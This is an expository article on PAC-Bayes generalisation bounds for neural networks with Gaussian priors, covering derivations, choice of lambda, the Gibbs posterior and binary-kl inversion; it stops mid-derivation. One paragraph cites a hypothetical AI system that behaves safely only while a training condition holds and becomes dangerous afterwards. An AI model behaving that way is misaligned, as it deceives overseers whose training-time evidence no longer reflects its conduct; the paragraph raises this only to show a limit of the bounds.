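# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds for neural networks with a Gaussian prior over the weights

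## What a PAC-Bayes bound guarantees and what it takes to compute one

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on a machine-learning model's loss on new data, computed from its training data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's term for guarantees that hold with high probability over the choice of training data. "Bayes" refers to the prior, a probability distribution over possible models that the user fixes before looking at the data. For a neural network, each setting of the weights is a possible model, and the usual prior is a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The bound adds to the training loss a penalty that grows as training moves further from the prior.

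### The held-out test set as a yardstick

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, uses the standard setup. The training set consists of n examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution, each an input paired with its correct label. A network has d weights, written together as w. A loss function scores each prediction, here between 0 and 1; the simplest one gives 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The training loss L̂(w) is the average loss over the training examples, and the test loss L(w) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. We cannot compute L(w) without knowing the distribution, so the aim is to bound the loss gap, L(w) − L̂(w).

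This is easy when the weights come first and the examples afterwards. The n losses are then independent numbers between 0 and 1 whose mean is L(w), and their average seldom falls far below that mean. Hoeffding's inequality gives the exact form. For one fixed w, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(w) ≤ L̂(w) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where log is the natural logarithm and L̂(w) is now the average loss on n examples that played no part in training. With 10,000 such examples and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to 0.012. A network that mislabels 3% of them therefore has a true error rate of at most 4.2%, at 95% confidence. Neither the size of the network nor the way it was trained enters the formula.

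A held-out bound requires data that the network can't train on. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) used datasets as small as 3,751 examples and reserved a tenth for testing. With about 375 test examples and their δ of 0.035, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.067 to the test error, and the network has a tenth less data to train on. They used sharper test-set bounds than Hoeffding's, but the difficulty is the same. Still, the held-out bound takes little computation and works for any network, so it is the natural standard for judging more elaborate bounds.

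### Why counting weights fails

The same formula does not hold if the training loss replaces the held-out loss, because w depends on the training examples. For example, if 1,024 classifiers assign yes-or-no labels by coin flip, on average one of them will correctly label a whole set of ten training examples. If the learner picks that classifier, its training loss is 0 but its test loss is 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each classifier separately, but not for one chosen because it fits the training examples.

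The standard fix is to make the inequality hold for every candidate simultaneously. If there are M candidates and the inequality fails for each with probability at most δ/M, the probability that it fails for any of them is at most δ. The margin becomes √( log(M/δ) / (2n) ), and the inequality holds for whichever candidate the learner picks. Alquier notes that this is useful only while log M is small compared with n.

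For modern networks the margin is large. A network with a million weights, stored at 32 bits each, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so log M is about 22 million. With 60,000 training examples, the margin is 13.6. Cutting the precision to one bit per weight still gives a margin of 2.4. Both bounds are vacuous, because we know without any data that the loss cannot exceed 1.

More refined measures of a network's capacity have a related problem. The best known is the VC dimension, roughly the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reports that the resulting bounds are intractable or vacuous for deep networks. This is to be expected, because standard image networks "easily fit a random labeling of the training data", a finding by Zhang and colleagues quoted in *Some Generalization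 Theory* (McAllester, 2017). With ten classes and random labels, such a network has a training error near 0 and a test error of 0.9. So a margin that depends only on the architecture and n, and holds for every data distribution, must be about 0.9 or more. A smaller margin must depend on which weights training found.

McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, used a bound with that property. It splits δ among the candidates according to a prior π rather than equally. The prior gives each candidate w a probability π(w) before the data arrive, and the log M in the margin becomes log(1/π(w)). For a candidate with prior probability 1/1000, this term is log 1000, or about 6.9, however many other candidates there are. Equal probabilities bring back log M, so the gain depends on having given higher probability to the right candidates.

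This approach also fails for individual real-valued weight vectors, because a Gaussian prior gives each one probability zero, which makes the penalty infinite. PAC-Bayes avoids this by bounding the average error under a distribution over weight vectors instead.

### Prior, posterior and the randomised network

The prior π is a distribution over weights fixed without the data used to evaluate the bound. The posterior ρ is any distribution over weights chosen after seeing the data. The terms come from Bayesian statistics, but, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues stress, ρ need not follow from π and the data by Bayes' rule. The user may choose it by any method.

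What ties them together is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the expected log-ratio of the two densities under the posterior:

KL(ρ‖π) = the average of log( ρ(w) / π(w) ) over weights w drawn from ρ.

The KL divergence is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It is zero when ρ and π are the same, positive otherwise, and infinite if ρ puts probability where π has none. If ρ is the prior restricted to a region A of weight space and renormalised, then KL(ρ‖π) = log(1/π(A)), which is McAllester's penalty for a single point with the region A in place of the point.

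For two Gaussians with the same variance σ² in every direction, centred at w₀ and m, the divergence is ‖m − w₀‖² / (2σ²). The number of weights d does not appear. A million weights that together move only a short distance cost little, and this is how a PAC-Bayes bound can survive where parameter counting cannot. (A larger σ makes the move cheaper still, but it also puts more noise on the weights, and the training loss suffers.)

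The distribution ρ defines a randomised network, which draws a new weight vector from ρ for each input and uses it to make one prediction. L(ρ) is the average of L(w) over weight vectors w drawn from ρ, and L̂(ρ) is the average of L̂(w) over the same distribution.

### The bound, and how to read it

Alquier starts from a bound due to Olivier Catoni. For losses between 0 and 1, fix a prior π, a number λ > 0 and a failure probability δ before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples, every posterior ρ satisfies

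L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) ) / λ.

The test loss of the randomised network is at most its training loss, plus a fixed term that shrinks with more data, plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The exponent λ sets the relative weight of the last two terms.

As an invented but plausible example, let n = 60,000, λ = 20,000 and δ = 0.05, with a training loss of 0.03 and a KL divergence of 1,000 nats. The fixed term, λ/(8n), is 0.042 and the complexity term, (KL + ln(1/δ))/λ, is 0.050, so the bound is 0.122. With a KL divergence of 100,000 nats, the bound would be about 5, which is vacuous. The confidence level has much less effect, since reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only 0.0002.

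Only the training set is random in this statement, because L(ρ) and L̂(ρ) already average over the random draw of weights. If a hundred laboratories each collected their own 60,000 examples and applied the bound with the same π and λ and δ = 0.05, the expected number of false bounds would be at most five. A laboratory could not tell from the value of its bound alone whether the bound was false.

Because the inequality covers all posteriors at once, the user can search for a good ρ on the same training data, and the result still holds if the search stops early or is done badly. The prior doesn't have to be true either. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, presents this as the point of the whole approach: the user can put whatever they know about the problem into the prior, and if that knowledge is wrong, the guarantee is looser but still valid.

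A PAC-Bayes bound does not guarantee in advance that learning will succeed. Guaranteeing a minimum level of performance after a given number of examples requires a further assumption, a point raised in *The State of Tight Bounds*, a discussion on the machine-learning blog hunch.net. A network that has learned nothing can also have a small loss gap, since a small gap is compatible with a high training loss, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) observe in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*.

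The guarantee also covers only the distribution the training data came from. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an AI system trained on safe responses under some condition that no longer holds once the system is in use. The training data are equally consistent with a system that is always safe and one that is safe while the condition holds but dangerous otherwise. A PAC-Bayes bound cannot distinguish the two, because L(ρ) is an average over the training distribution, where the condition always holds.

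The bound does not by itself guarantee anything about a single weight vector. An average test loss of 0.12 could mean that 12% of the networks drawn from ρ are wrong on every input and the rest are always right. The network at the centre of ρ, which is usually the one to be deployed, could in principle be among the 12%. Bazinet and colleagues list this as a drawback when they compare PAC-Bayes bounds with other methods. The bounds are computable, can be non-vacuous and need no extra data, but they do not apply to an arbitrary network without modification.

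A certificate, the number that the bound gives for a particular network and dataset, can also be true but useless. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore want certificates to be tight as well as non-vacuous, meaning that they have the same order of magnitude as the best test-set error reported for the dataset. On their four small datasets, the largest with 11,183 examples, PAC-Bayes certificates were competitive with bounds computed from held-out test data, and holding data out hurt the networks most when data were scarce. The networks had only three layers, with 100 units in each hidden layer, so the comparison may differ at larger scale.

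### Where the idea came from

The first result of this kind appeared in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997). Shawe-Taylor's later slides, *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, describe it as a bound based on the largest sphere that fits inside the set of classifiers consistent with the training data. It still depended on the number of dimensions. McAllester's 1998 paper had the countable bound described above and another for a predictor drawn at random from the prior restricted to a chosen subset. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended the approach to arbitrary posteriors. The 2003 journal version has a more direct proof, which McAllester credits to Robert Schapire, and puts the KL divergence under a square root, with no λ to choose. The first non-vacuous bound for a network with more weights than training examples came almost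 two decades after the 1999 paper.

### The order of work

Computing a certificate takes six steps, and the order matters because the prior must not depend on the data that evaluate the bound.

1. Pick a loss. The bound above needs values between 0 and 1. The error rate qualifies but gives gradient descent nothing to follow, and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, has no upper limit. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues put a floor under the network's predicted probabilities and rescale the result to fit. Keeping an unbounded loss requires a different argument.

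2. Fix the prior, along with λ (if the bound has one) and δ. For a Gaussian this means a centre and a variance. The centre can be the random initial weights, or weights trained on a part of the data that the final evaluation leaves out.

3. Train the network. The bound places no condition on the optimiser, the number of passes over the data or the stopping rule.

4. Fit the posterior, typically a Gaussian around the trained weights. Too little noise makes the KL divergence large and too much ruins the training loss. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues merge this step with training: they start the posterior at the prior and run gradient descent on an objective derived from a PAC-Bayes bound.

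5. Compute the KL divergence. Two Gaussians have an exact formula.

6. Evaluate the bound. L̂(ρ) is an average over infinitely many weight vectors, so it has to be estimated by sampling, and the sampling error needs its own share of the failure probability. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues drew 150,000 weight vectors and allowed 0.01 for this on top of 0.025 for the bound itself, which is where their total of 0.035 comes from.

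## Deriving the bound with an exponential moment and a change of measure

Catoni's bound has a short proof. It starts with the loss gap of one fixed network, averages over the prior, and then extends the result to every posterior by adding a KL divergence term. Only the first step uses the assumption that losses lie between 0 and 1, so someone with a different loss can replace that step and keep the rest.

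Below, E_S stands for the average over training sets of n independent examples, E_π for the average over weights drawn from the prior, and E_ρ for the average over weights drawn from the posterior.

### One fixed network

For a weight vector w fixed before the data arrive, the loss gap L(w) − L̂(w) varies only with the training set and has an average of zero. The proof uses the average of the exponential of λ times the gap, for some fixed λ > 0. Exponentials grow so fast that this average can stay small only if large positive gaps are rare.

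They also turn sums into products. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, then λ times the gap is the sum of the n terms (λ/n)(L(w) − ℓᵢ). The examples are independent, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

E_S exp( λ(L(w) − L̂(w)) ) = the product over i of E_S exp( (λ/n)(L(w) − ℓᵢ) ).

Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor. If a random variable Z has mean zero and takes values in an interval of length 1, then for any real number t,

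E exp(tZ) ≤ exp(t²/8).

To prove this, let ψ(t) = log E exp(tZ), the log-moment generating function of Z. At t = 0, ψ is zero, and its slope is the mean of Z, which is also zero. Its second derivative at t is the variance of Z under a new distribution, obtained by multiplying the probability of each value z by exp(tz) and renormalising. Under this distribution Z still lies in the same interval of length 1, so its variance is at most 1/4, the value reached when each endpoint has probability 1/2. Since ψ and its slope are zero at t = 0 and its second derivative never exceeds 1/4, ψ(t) is at most t²/8. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, instead gets the 1/4 by replacing the exponential with the straight line that joins its values at the two endpoints.

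Setting t = λ/n gives n factors of at most exp(λ²/(8n²)), so

E_S exp( λ(L(w) − L̂(w)) ) ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) ).

Seldin notes that the proof breaks down if the examples are not independent, and that an average over dependent examples need not approach its expectation at all. In a mild case, where a training file lists every example twice, only n/2 of the n examples are independent, and the right-hand side becomes exp(λ²/(4n)). Someone who trains on shifted or rotated copies of the same images should therefore count only the originals in n and evaluate the bound on them.

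The lemma is also loose. It allows for a loss variance of 0.25, the variance of a fair coin flip, but a network with a 3% error rate has a loss variance of 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029, which is less than an eighth of that. The binary-kl bound removes much of this looseness.

### Averaging over the prior

The inequality holds for each w separately, and the right-hand side is the same for all of them. It therefore also holds on average over weights drawn from the prior:

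E_π E_S exp( λ(L(w) − L̂(w)) ) ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) ).

The next step swaps the two averages, putting the average over training sets on the outside. Fubini's theorem allows this because the prior is the same for every training set. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, identify this as a step where the proof needs a prior that does not depend on the data.

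If the prior depends on the data, we cannot swap the expectations over the weights and the data. The weights are drawn from a distribution already fitted to the data, so Hoeffding's lemma does not apply to them.

The inequality can fail by a wide margin when the "prior" is chosen using the training data, as in the example of the 1,024 coin-flipping classifiers. With ten training examples and λ = 10, the right-hand side is exp(100/80), or about 3.5. If the "prior" puts all its weight on whichever classifier fits the training examples best, then for about 63% of training sets that classifier makes no training mistakes, its loss gap is 1/2, and the exponential is about 148. The average over all training sets is about 114, far above 3.5.

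If the posterior is the same as the prior, the KL divergence is zero. With δ = 0.05 and a training loss of 0, Catoni's formula then gives a bound of 0.42, although the true loss is 0.5. This bound fails for 63% of training sets, when it should fail for at most 5%. With a legitimate prior that gives each of the 1024 classifiers equal weight, the KL divergence for choosing the best one is log 1024, or 6.9 nats, and the bound becomes 1.12, which is valid but vacuous.

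### Markov's inequality

For a given training set, the average of the exponential over the prior is a positive number X. The average of X over training sets is at most exp(λ²/(8n)).

Markov's inequality states that a positive random variable reaches 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. If a variable with an average of 1 reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would push the average above 1. Applying this to X and taking logarithms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

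log E_π exp( λ(L(w) − L̂(w)) ) ≤ λ²/(8n) + log(1/δ).

The rest of the proof needs no further probabilistic argument. If the training set satisfies this one inequality, the bound holds for every posterior. Seldin stresses that, unlike in the union bound, the probabilistic argument applies to only one random quantity, which is why the method still works when there are uncountably many networks.

### From the prior to every posterior

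What remains is a statement about the prior. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, also called the change of measure, turns it into one about posteriors. For any function h of the weights with E_π exp(h) finite, and any distribution ρ,

E_ρ h ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + log E_π exp(h).

The proof uses a reweighted version of the prior,

π_h(w) = π(w) exp(h(w)) / E_π exp(h).

From this definition,

log( ρ(w)/π_h(w) ) = log( ρ(w)/π(w) ) − h(w) + log E_π exp(h).

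Averaging over weights drawn from ρ gives

KL(ρ‖π_h) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ h + log E_π exp(h).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the inequality follows, with equality exactly when ρ = π_h. If KL(ρ‖π) is infinite, there is nothing to prove. According to Chugg and colleagues, Kullback stated the result for finite sets in 1959, and Donsker and Varadhan proved the general version in 1975, as did Csiszár separately.

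To see why the inequality makes sense, suppose h is very large in a tiny region of weight space. If the prior gives this region a probability of exp(−1000), the region barely affects the average of h under the prior. A posterior entirely inside the region could make the average of h very large, but its KL divergence from the prior would be at least 1,000 nats.

For the PAC-Bayes bound, take h(w) = λ(L(w) − L̂(w)), as *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) also does. Together with the inequality from the Markov step this gives

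λ( L(ρ) − L̂(ρ) ) ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + λ²/(8n) + log(1/δ),

and dividing by λ gives Catoni's bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior ρ,

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) ) / λ.

Alquier changes measure before applying Markov's inequality, inside the average over training sets, and arrives at the same bound.

The change-of-measure inequality is an equality when the posterior is proportional to π(w) exp(λ(L(w) − L̂(w))), which favours networks with the largest gaps between true and empirical loss. The bound therefore has to allow for a learner that seeks out the most overfitted networks. A real training procedure probably overfits less, but the difference can't be computed without knowing L.

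The same proof gives a family of bounds. Seldin states it for any function of the weights and the training set whose exponential moment can be bounded. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) replaces λ²/(8n) with a general function Ψ of λ, the prior, the data distribution and the number of examples. Bounds for unbounded losses start from that form.

### What each term covers

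The term λ/(8n) comes from Hoeffding's lemma and accounts for the sampling noise in the training loss of a fixed network. It would be there even without any training.

The term log(1/δ)/λ comes from Markov's inequality and accounts for the chance that the training set is unrepresentative. Alquier also proves a version without this term, using Jensen's inequality instead of Markov's. That version holds only on average over training sets, so it gives little information about any particular one.

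The term KL(ρ‖π)/λ accounts for choosing ρ after seeing the data. If ρ = π, the term is zero, and choosing the best λ gives Hoeffding's margin for a single fixed network. Seldin compares a VC bound to a buffet, where customers pay at the entrance to eat anything they like, and a PAC-Bayes bound to a restaurant, where they pay on the way out for what they took.

A finite set of M networks gives a useful check. Let the prior be 1/M for each, and let the posterior put all its weight on one network w. The KL divergence is log M, so

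L(w) ≤ L̂(w) + λ/(8n) + log(M/δ)/λ.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √( 8n log(M/δ) ), where the margin is √( log(M/δ) / (2n) ), exactly as in the union bound. Van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, accordingly describes the PAC-Bayes argument as a continuous version of the union bound. (In this example, Alquier's tutorial mistakenly puts the logarithm in the denominator of the formula for λ, but the final margin is correct.)

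The PAC-Bayes bound can be tighter than the union bound when several networks are equally good. Suppose 16 of 1,024 candidates tie for the lowest training loss. Picking one gives a complexity term of log 1024, or 6.9 nats. A posterior spread evenly over all 16 has the same training loss but a complexity term of only log 64, or 4.2 nats. This is the reason to put noise on a neural network's weights. If the training loss hardly changes within some region, a posterior that fills the region has a smaller complexity term than one concentrated in a small part of it.

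### The best λ and the square-root form

Write B for KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ). The margin is then λ/(8n) + B/λ. One part grows with λ and the other shrinks, and the sum is smallest where they are equal, at

λ = √(8nB), which gives a margin of √( B/(2n) ).

If the KL divergence is 5,000 nats, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.025, then log(1/δ) is 3.7 and B is about 5,004. The best λ is about 44,700, both parts equal 0.112, and the loss gap is at most 0.224. A network with a training loss of 0.03 would have a bound of about 0.25.

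The best λ is always 4n times the margin it produces, which is useful for checking a calculation. Here, 4 × 50,000 × 0.224 is about 44,700. The margin is not very sensitive to small errors in λ. If λ is too large or too small by a factor of c, the margin grows by a factor of (c + 1/c)/2, which is 1.25 for c = 2 and less than 1.005 for c = 1.1.

### Why λ has to come before the data

The proof requires λ to be chosen independently of the training data, but the formula for the best λ contains the KL divergence, which is known only after training. We therefore cannot train the network, compute the KL divergence, substitute the best λ and report √(B/(2n)).

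Chugg and colleagues point out that the statement fixes the prior, δ, n and λ before the phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ". Each value of λ, such as 10,000 or 44,700, has its own collection of training sets on which the bound fails, with a total probability of at most δ. If someone picks λ after looking at the data, the bound can fail on a training set from any of these collections, and their combined probability may be well above δ. The problem appears in the first step of the algebra, where Hoeffding's lemma treats λ as a constant.

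Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, find this mistake in two published extensions of McAllester's bound to sub-Gaussian losses, one by Guedj and Pujol and the other by Hellström and Durisi, who later corrected theirs. The mistake is even easier to make in code, where one can add λ to the parameters that gradient descent adjusts. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* warns against doing this.

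The restriction applies only to the λ in the final certificate. The training objective can use any λ, tuned in any way, because the bound holds for every posterior, however the user found it.

One valid option is to set λ using a guess at the KL divergence. If the guess is 5,000 nats and the true value is 20,000, λ is half its optimal value, and the margin is 0.56 instead of 0.45.

For a countable set of networks, van Erven describes a method that gives each network its own λ in advance, computed from its prior probability. A union bound then covers all the networks without loosening the bound. The method fails for a posterior spread over many networks because, with a different λ for each, the proof would bound an average of the loss gaps weighted by the λs instead of the plain average.

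### Repairing the problem with a grid

The usual remedy is to choose K values of λ in advance and give each a failure probability of δ/K. By the union bound, all K inequalities hold with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user may pick whichever gives the smallest bound. This replaces log(1/δ) with log(K/δ) in the formula and changes nothing else.

Alquier discusses two grids for λ. One contains every whole number from 1 to n and adds a penalty of log n nats. The other, used by Langford and Caruana and later by Catoni, contains only the powers of e up to n and adds about log log n. When the KL divergence is large, the spacing of the grid matters more than its size, so the second grid does worse in the example above. With n = 50,000, it has 11 values and adds only 2.4 nats, but its largest value is 22,026, about half the best λ, and the margin rises from 0.224 to 0.282. The whole-number grid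 adds 10.8 nats, which is small compared with the KL divergence of 5,000, and the margin stays at 0.224.

A geometric grid with closer spacing combines the advantages. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) suggests choosing the endpoints by bounding the data-dependent parts of the formula for the best λ. The KL divergence is at least zero, so the best λ is at least √(8n log(1/δ)), or 1,215. A best λ above 4n, or 200,000, would mean a margin above 1. A grid that covers this range in steps of 10% has 54 values and adds 4.0 nats, and the margin stays at 0.224.

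Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues divide up the possible values of the KL divergence instead. Cut the range from 0 to n into n bands, each one nat wide. For each band, fix in advance the λ that suits its upper end, and give the band a failure probability of δ/n. After training, the KL divergence falls into one of the bands, and the λ for that band is at most one nat out of date. The result has no λ left in it: with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior with a KL divergence of at most n satisfies

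L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + √( ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(n/δ) + 1 ) / (2n) ).

The square-root form is therefore valid with an extra log n + 1 nats. In the example this is 11.8 nats, and the margin is again 0.224. A posterior with a KL divergence above n would have a margin above 0.7, so excluding such posteriors loses little. The method was developed for losses with more general tails, where the best λ may have no explicit formula.

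The sample size n also has to come before the data. A team that keeps collecting examples until its certificate looks good has chosen n by looking, and the bound no longer applies. Chugg and colleagues prove a version that holds at every sample size t simultaneously. They replace Markov's inequality with Ville's, which controls a whole sequence of random variables at once. The user still fixes λ and a planned size n, and the margin after t examples is

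λ/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) ) / (λt/n).

At t = n this equals the ordinary margin, so the protection does not widen the margin at the planned sample size. For t > n, the term containing the KL divergence keeps shrinking as t grows, while λ/(8n) stays constant.

### The Gibbs posterior

For a fixed λ, some posterior must make the bound as small as possible. Since λ/(8n) and log(1/δ)/λ do not depend on ρ, the task is to minimise L̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ. The equation behind the Donsker–Varadhan inequality solves this too, with h(w) = −λL̂(w). The reweighted prior is now

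ρ_λ(w) = π(w) exp(−λL̂(w)) / E_π exp(−λL̂),

and rearranging the equation gives, for every ρ,

L̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ = −(1/λ) log E_π exp(−λL̂) + KL(ρ‖ρ_λ)/λ.

Only the last term depends on ρ. It is zero when ρ = ρ_λ and positive otherwise. The minimiser ρ_λ is called the Gibbs posterior, and the smallest bound that a given prior and λ allow is

−(1/λ) log E_π exp(−λL̂) + λ/(8n) + log(1/δ)/λ.

The Gibbs posterior shifts probability from the prior towards networks with a low training loss. It equals the prior at λ = 0 and concentrates on the networks that fit the training data best as λ grows. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, then λ = n reproduces Bayes' rule, but that loss has no upper bound, so this proof does not cover it.

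Alquier points out that λ affects the Gibbs posterior as well as the bound, so choosing λ to minimise a loose bound can lead to poor predictions. For a network trained by some other method, a poor λ only loosens the bound. To choose λ from a grid, one computes the Gibbs posterior for each value and keeps the one with the lowest bound.

For a neural network, computing ρ_λ would require averaging exp(−λL̂) over millions of dimensions. In practice, people use a Gaussian posterior ρ instead. By the equation above, the resulting bound is exactly KL(ρ‖ρ_λ)/λ higher than the best possible one.

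### An example with two predictors

In *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (2025), Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. There are two predictors and n = 500 examples. One predictor has a training loss of 0 and the other a training loss of 1/2. The prior gives each a probability of 1/2, δ is 0.05, and λ is 100. (They use the letter λ for the reciprocal, so their text has 0.01.)

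The Gibbs posterior multiplies the perfect predictor's prior weight by exp(0) = 1 and the other predictor's by exp(−50) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²². After renormalising, practically all the weight is on the perfect predictor.

| Part of the bound | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss of the posterior | about 10⁻²² | 0.000 |
| Sampling noise, λ/(8n) | 100/4,000 | 0.025 |
| Choice, KL(ρ‖π)/λ | log 2 / 100 | 0.007 |
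| Confidence, log(1/δ)/λ | log 20 / 100 | 0.030 |
| Bound on the test loss | sum | 0.062 |

A single predictor fixed in advance would have almost the same bound, since choosing between two predictors adds only 0.007. The best λ would have been about 121, which gives 0.061, the same as the union bound over two predictors.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues compare this with a prior that puts all its weight on one predictor with a training loss of 0.1. The posterior then has to be the same as the prior, since any other posterior has an infinite KL divergence from it. The bound is 0.1 + 0.025 + 0.030, or 0.155. This is more than twice the bound for the two-predictor prior, even though that prior has a higher average training loss, 0.25. A prior can give weight to bad predictors and still lead to a small bound, provided it also gives enough weight to a good one. With λ still at 100, the two-predictor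 prior gives the smaller bound until the probability it assigns to the perfect predictor falls below about 1 in 22,000, where a posterior concentrated on that predictor has a KL divergence of 10 nats.

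## Choosing the form of the bound for losses between 0 and 1

The binary-kl bound uses the same assumptions as Catoni's bound but avoids the looseness of Hoeffding's lemma by adapting to the error rate. In the earlier example, with a training loss of 0.03, n = 50,000 and a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, it gives 0.17 instead of 0.25.

### The binary-kl bound

The binary kl is the KL divergence between two coin flips. If the first coin lands heads with probability q and the second with probability p,

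kl(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1−q) log( (1−q)/(1−p) ).

It is zero when p = q and grows as p moves away from q. The bound uses it instead of subtraction to compare the training loss with the test loss. Fix a prior before seeing the data, and let n be at least 8. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ satisfies

kl( L̂(ρ) ‖ L(ρ) ) ≤ K, where K = ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Capital KL compares two distributions over weights, and small kl compares two numbers between 0 and 1. There is no λ to choose.

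John Langford and Matthias Seeger published the first version of this bound in 2001. The constant 2√n comes from Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004), and *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) still states the bound in this form. An older version has 2n instead of 2√n and divides by n − 1. Maurer calculated that if the older version gives some bound with a failure probability of 1/100 at n = 10,000, the new one gives the same bound with a failure probability below 1/10,000. The two versions differ by a few nats, which hardly matters for a neural network with a KL divergence in the thousands.

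### Why the exponential moment is sharper

The proof follows the same steps as before, with h(w) = n·kl(L̂(w)‖L(w)) in place of λ(L(w) − L̂(w)). The only new calculation is the exponential moment of h(w) for a fixed network.

Suppose each loss is 0 or 1 and the network's true error rate is p. The probability of k errors on n examples is C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. The definition of kl gives

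exp( n·kl(k/n‖p) ) = (k/n)ᵏ (1−k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / ( pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ).

In the product of the two, p cancels:

E_S exp( n·kl(L̂(w)‖L(w)) ) = the sum over k from 0 to n of C(n,k) (k/n)ᵏ (1−k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Each term is the probability of exactly k errors for a network whose true error rate is k/n. Most of the n + 1 terms are of order 1/√n, so their sum is of order √n. Maurer proves that the sum lies between √n and 2√n for n ≥ 8. The moment is the same for every error rate strictly between 0 and 1, whereas Hoeffding's lemma is close to an equality only for error rates near 1/2.

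The upper limit of 2√n still holds when losses can also fall between 0 and 1. Replacing each loss ℓ with a coin flip that gives 1 with probability ℓ cannot decrease the expected value of exp(n·kl), because exp(n·kl) is convex in the losses.

Markov's inequality and the change of measure then imply that the average of kl(L̂(w)‖L(w)) over the posterior is at most K. The binary kl is convex, so the kl between the average losses is no larger than this average and is therefore also at most K, which is the bound.

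Because of the lower limit of √n, this proof needs a term of about log √n. For a single network fixed in advance, however, Seldin gives a version with only log(1/δ)/n on the right, which also applies to held-out test sets. For the network with 3% errors on 10,000 held-out examples, this version lowers the bound on the true error rate from 4.2% to 3.4%. A fair comparison between PAC-Bayes and held-out data therefore uses the binary kl for both.

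### Inverting the bound

To get a certificate, we need the largest test loss p that satisfies kl(q‖p) ≤ K, where q is the training loss. Call it kl⁻¹(q, K). It has a simple formula when q = 0, namely 1 − e^(−K), but in general it requires a numerical search. The slope of kl as p changes is

(1−q)/(1−p) − q/p = (p−q) / ( p(1−p) ).

The derivative of kl with respect to p is positive for p > q, so kl increases from zero to infinity as p goes from q to 1 and equals K exactly once in that range.

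Bisection is the safest method. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) describes a procedure that starts with the interval from q to 1 and computes kl at the midpoint. If the result is above K, the midpoint becomes the new upper end; if it is below K, the new lower end. These steps repeat until the interval is short enough. Thirty steps shrink its length to less than a billionth. For a certificate, reporting the upper end is best, so that rounding never makes the bound too small.

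Newton's method needs fewer steps. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, start from q + √(K/2), which is always at or above the answer, and apply the update

p ← p − ( kl(q‖p) − K ) / slope

five times. (Their appendix has a misprint in the numerator, which evaluates the function at K instead of at p.) With q = 0.02 and K = 0.05, the starting value is 0.178 and the first two updates give 0.105 and 0.0986, which is already correct to three decimal places.

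Newton's method converges from this starting point. The function kl is convex in p, as *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (2022) shows by computing its second derivative. When Newton's method starts above the solution on an increasing convex function, it moves down towards the solution without overshooting, so every intermediate value is a valid bound. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) solves a convex optimisation problem instead, because Newton's method has no general guarantee of convergence.

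A small weakness of Dziugaite and Roy's procedure is that it returns 1 whenever the starting value is 1 or more, even when the exact answer is lower. With q = 0.02 and K = 2, for example, the exact answer is 0.88.

### Explicit formulas

An explicit formula is easier to analyse and to differentiate. Most of the common ones follow from the slope. The binary kl is the area under the curve (x−q)/(x(1−x)) between x = q and x = p, and x(1−x) is the variance of a coin flip with probability x of heads. Replacing this variance with a larger constant V makes the area smaller and easy to compute:

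kl(q‖p) ≥ (p−q)² / (2V).

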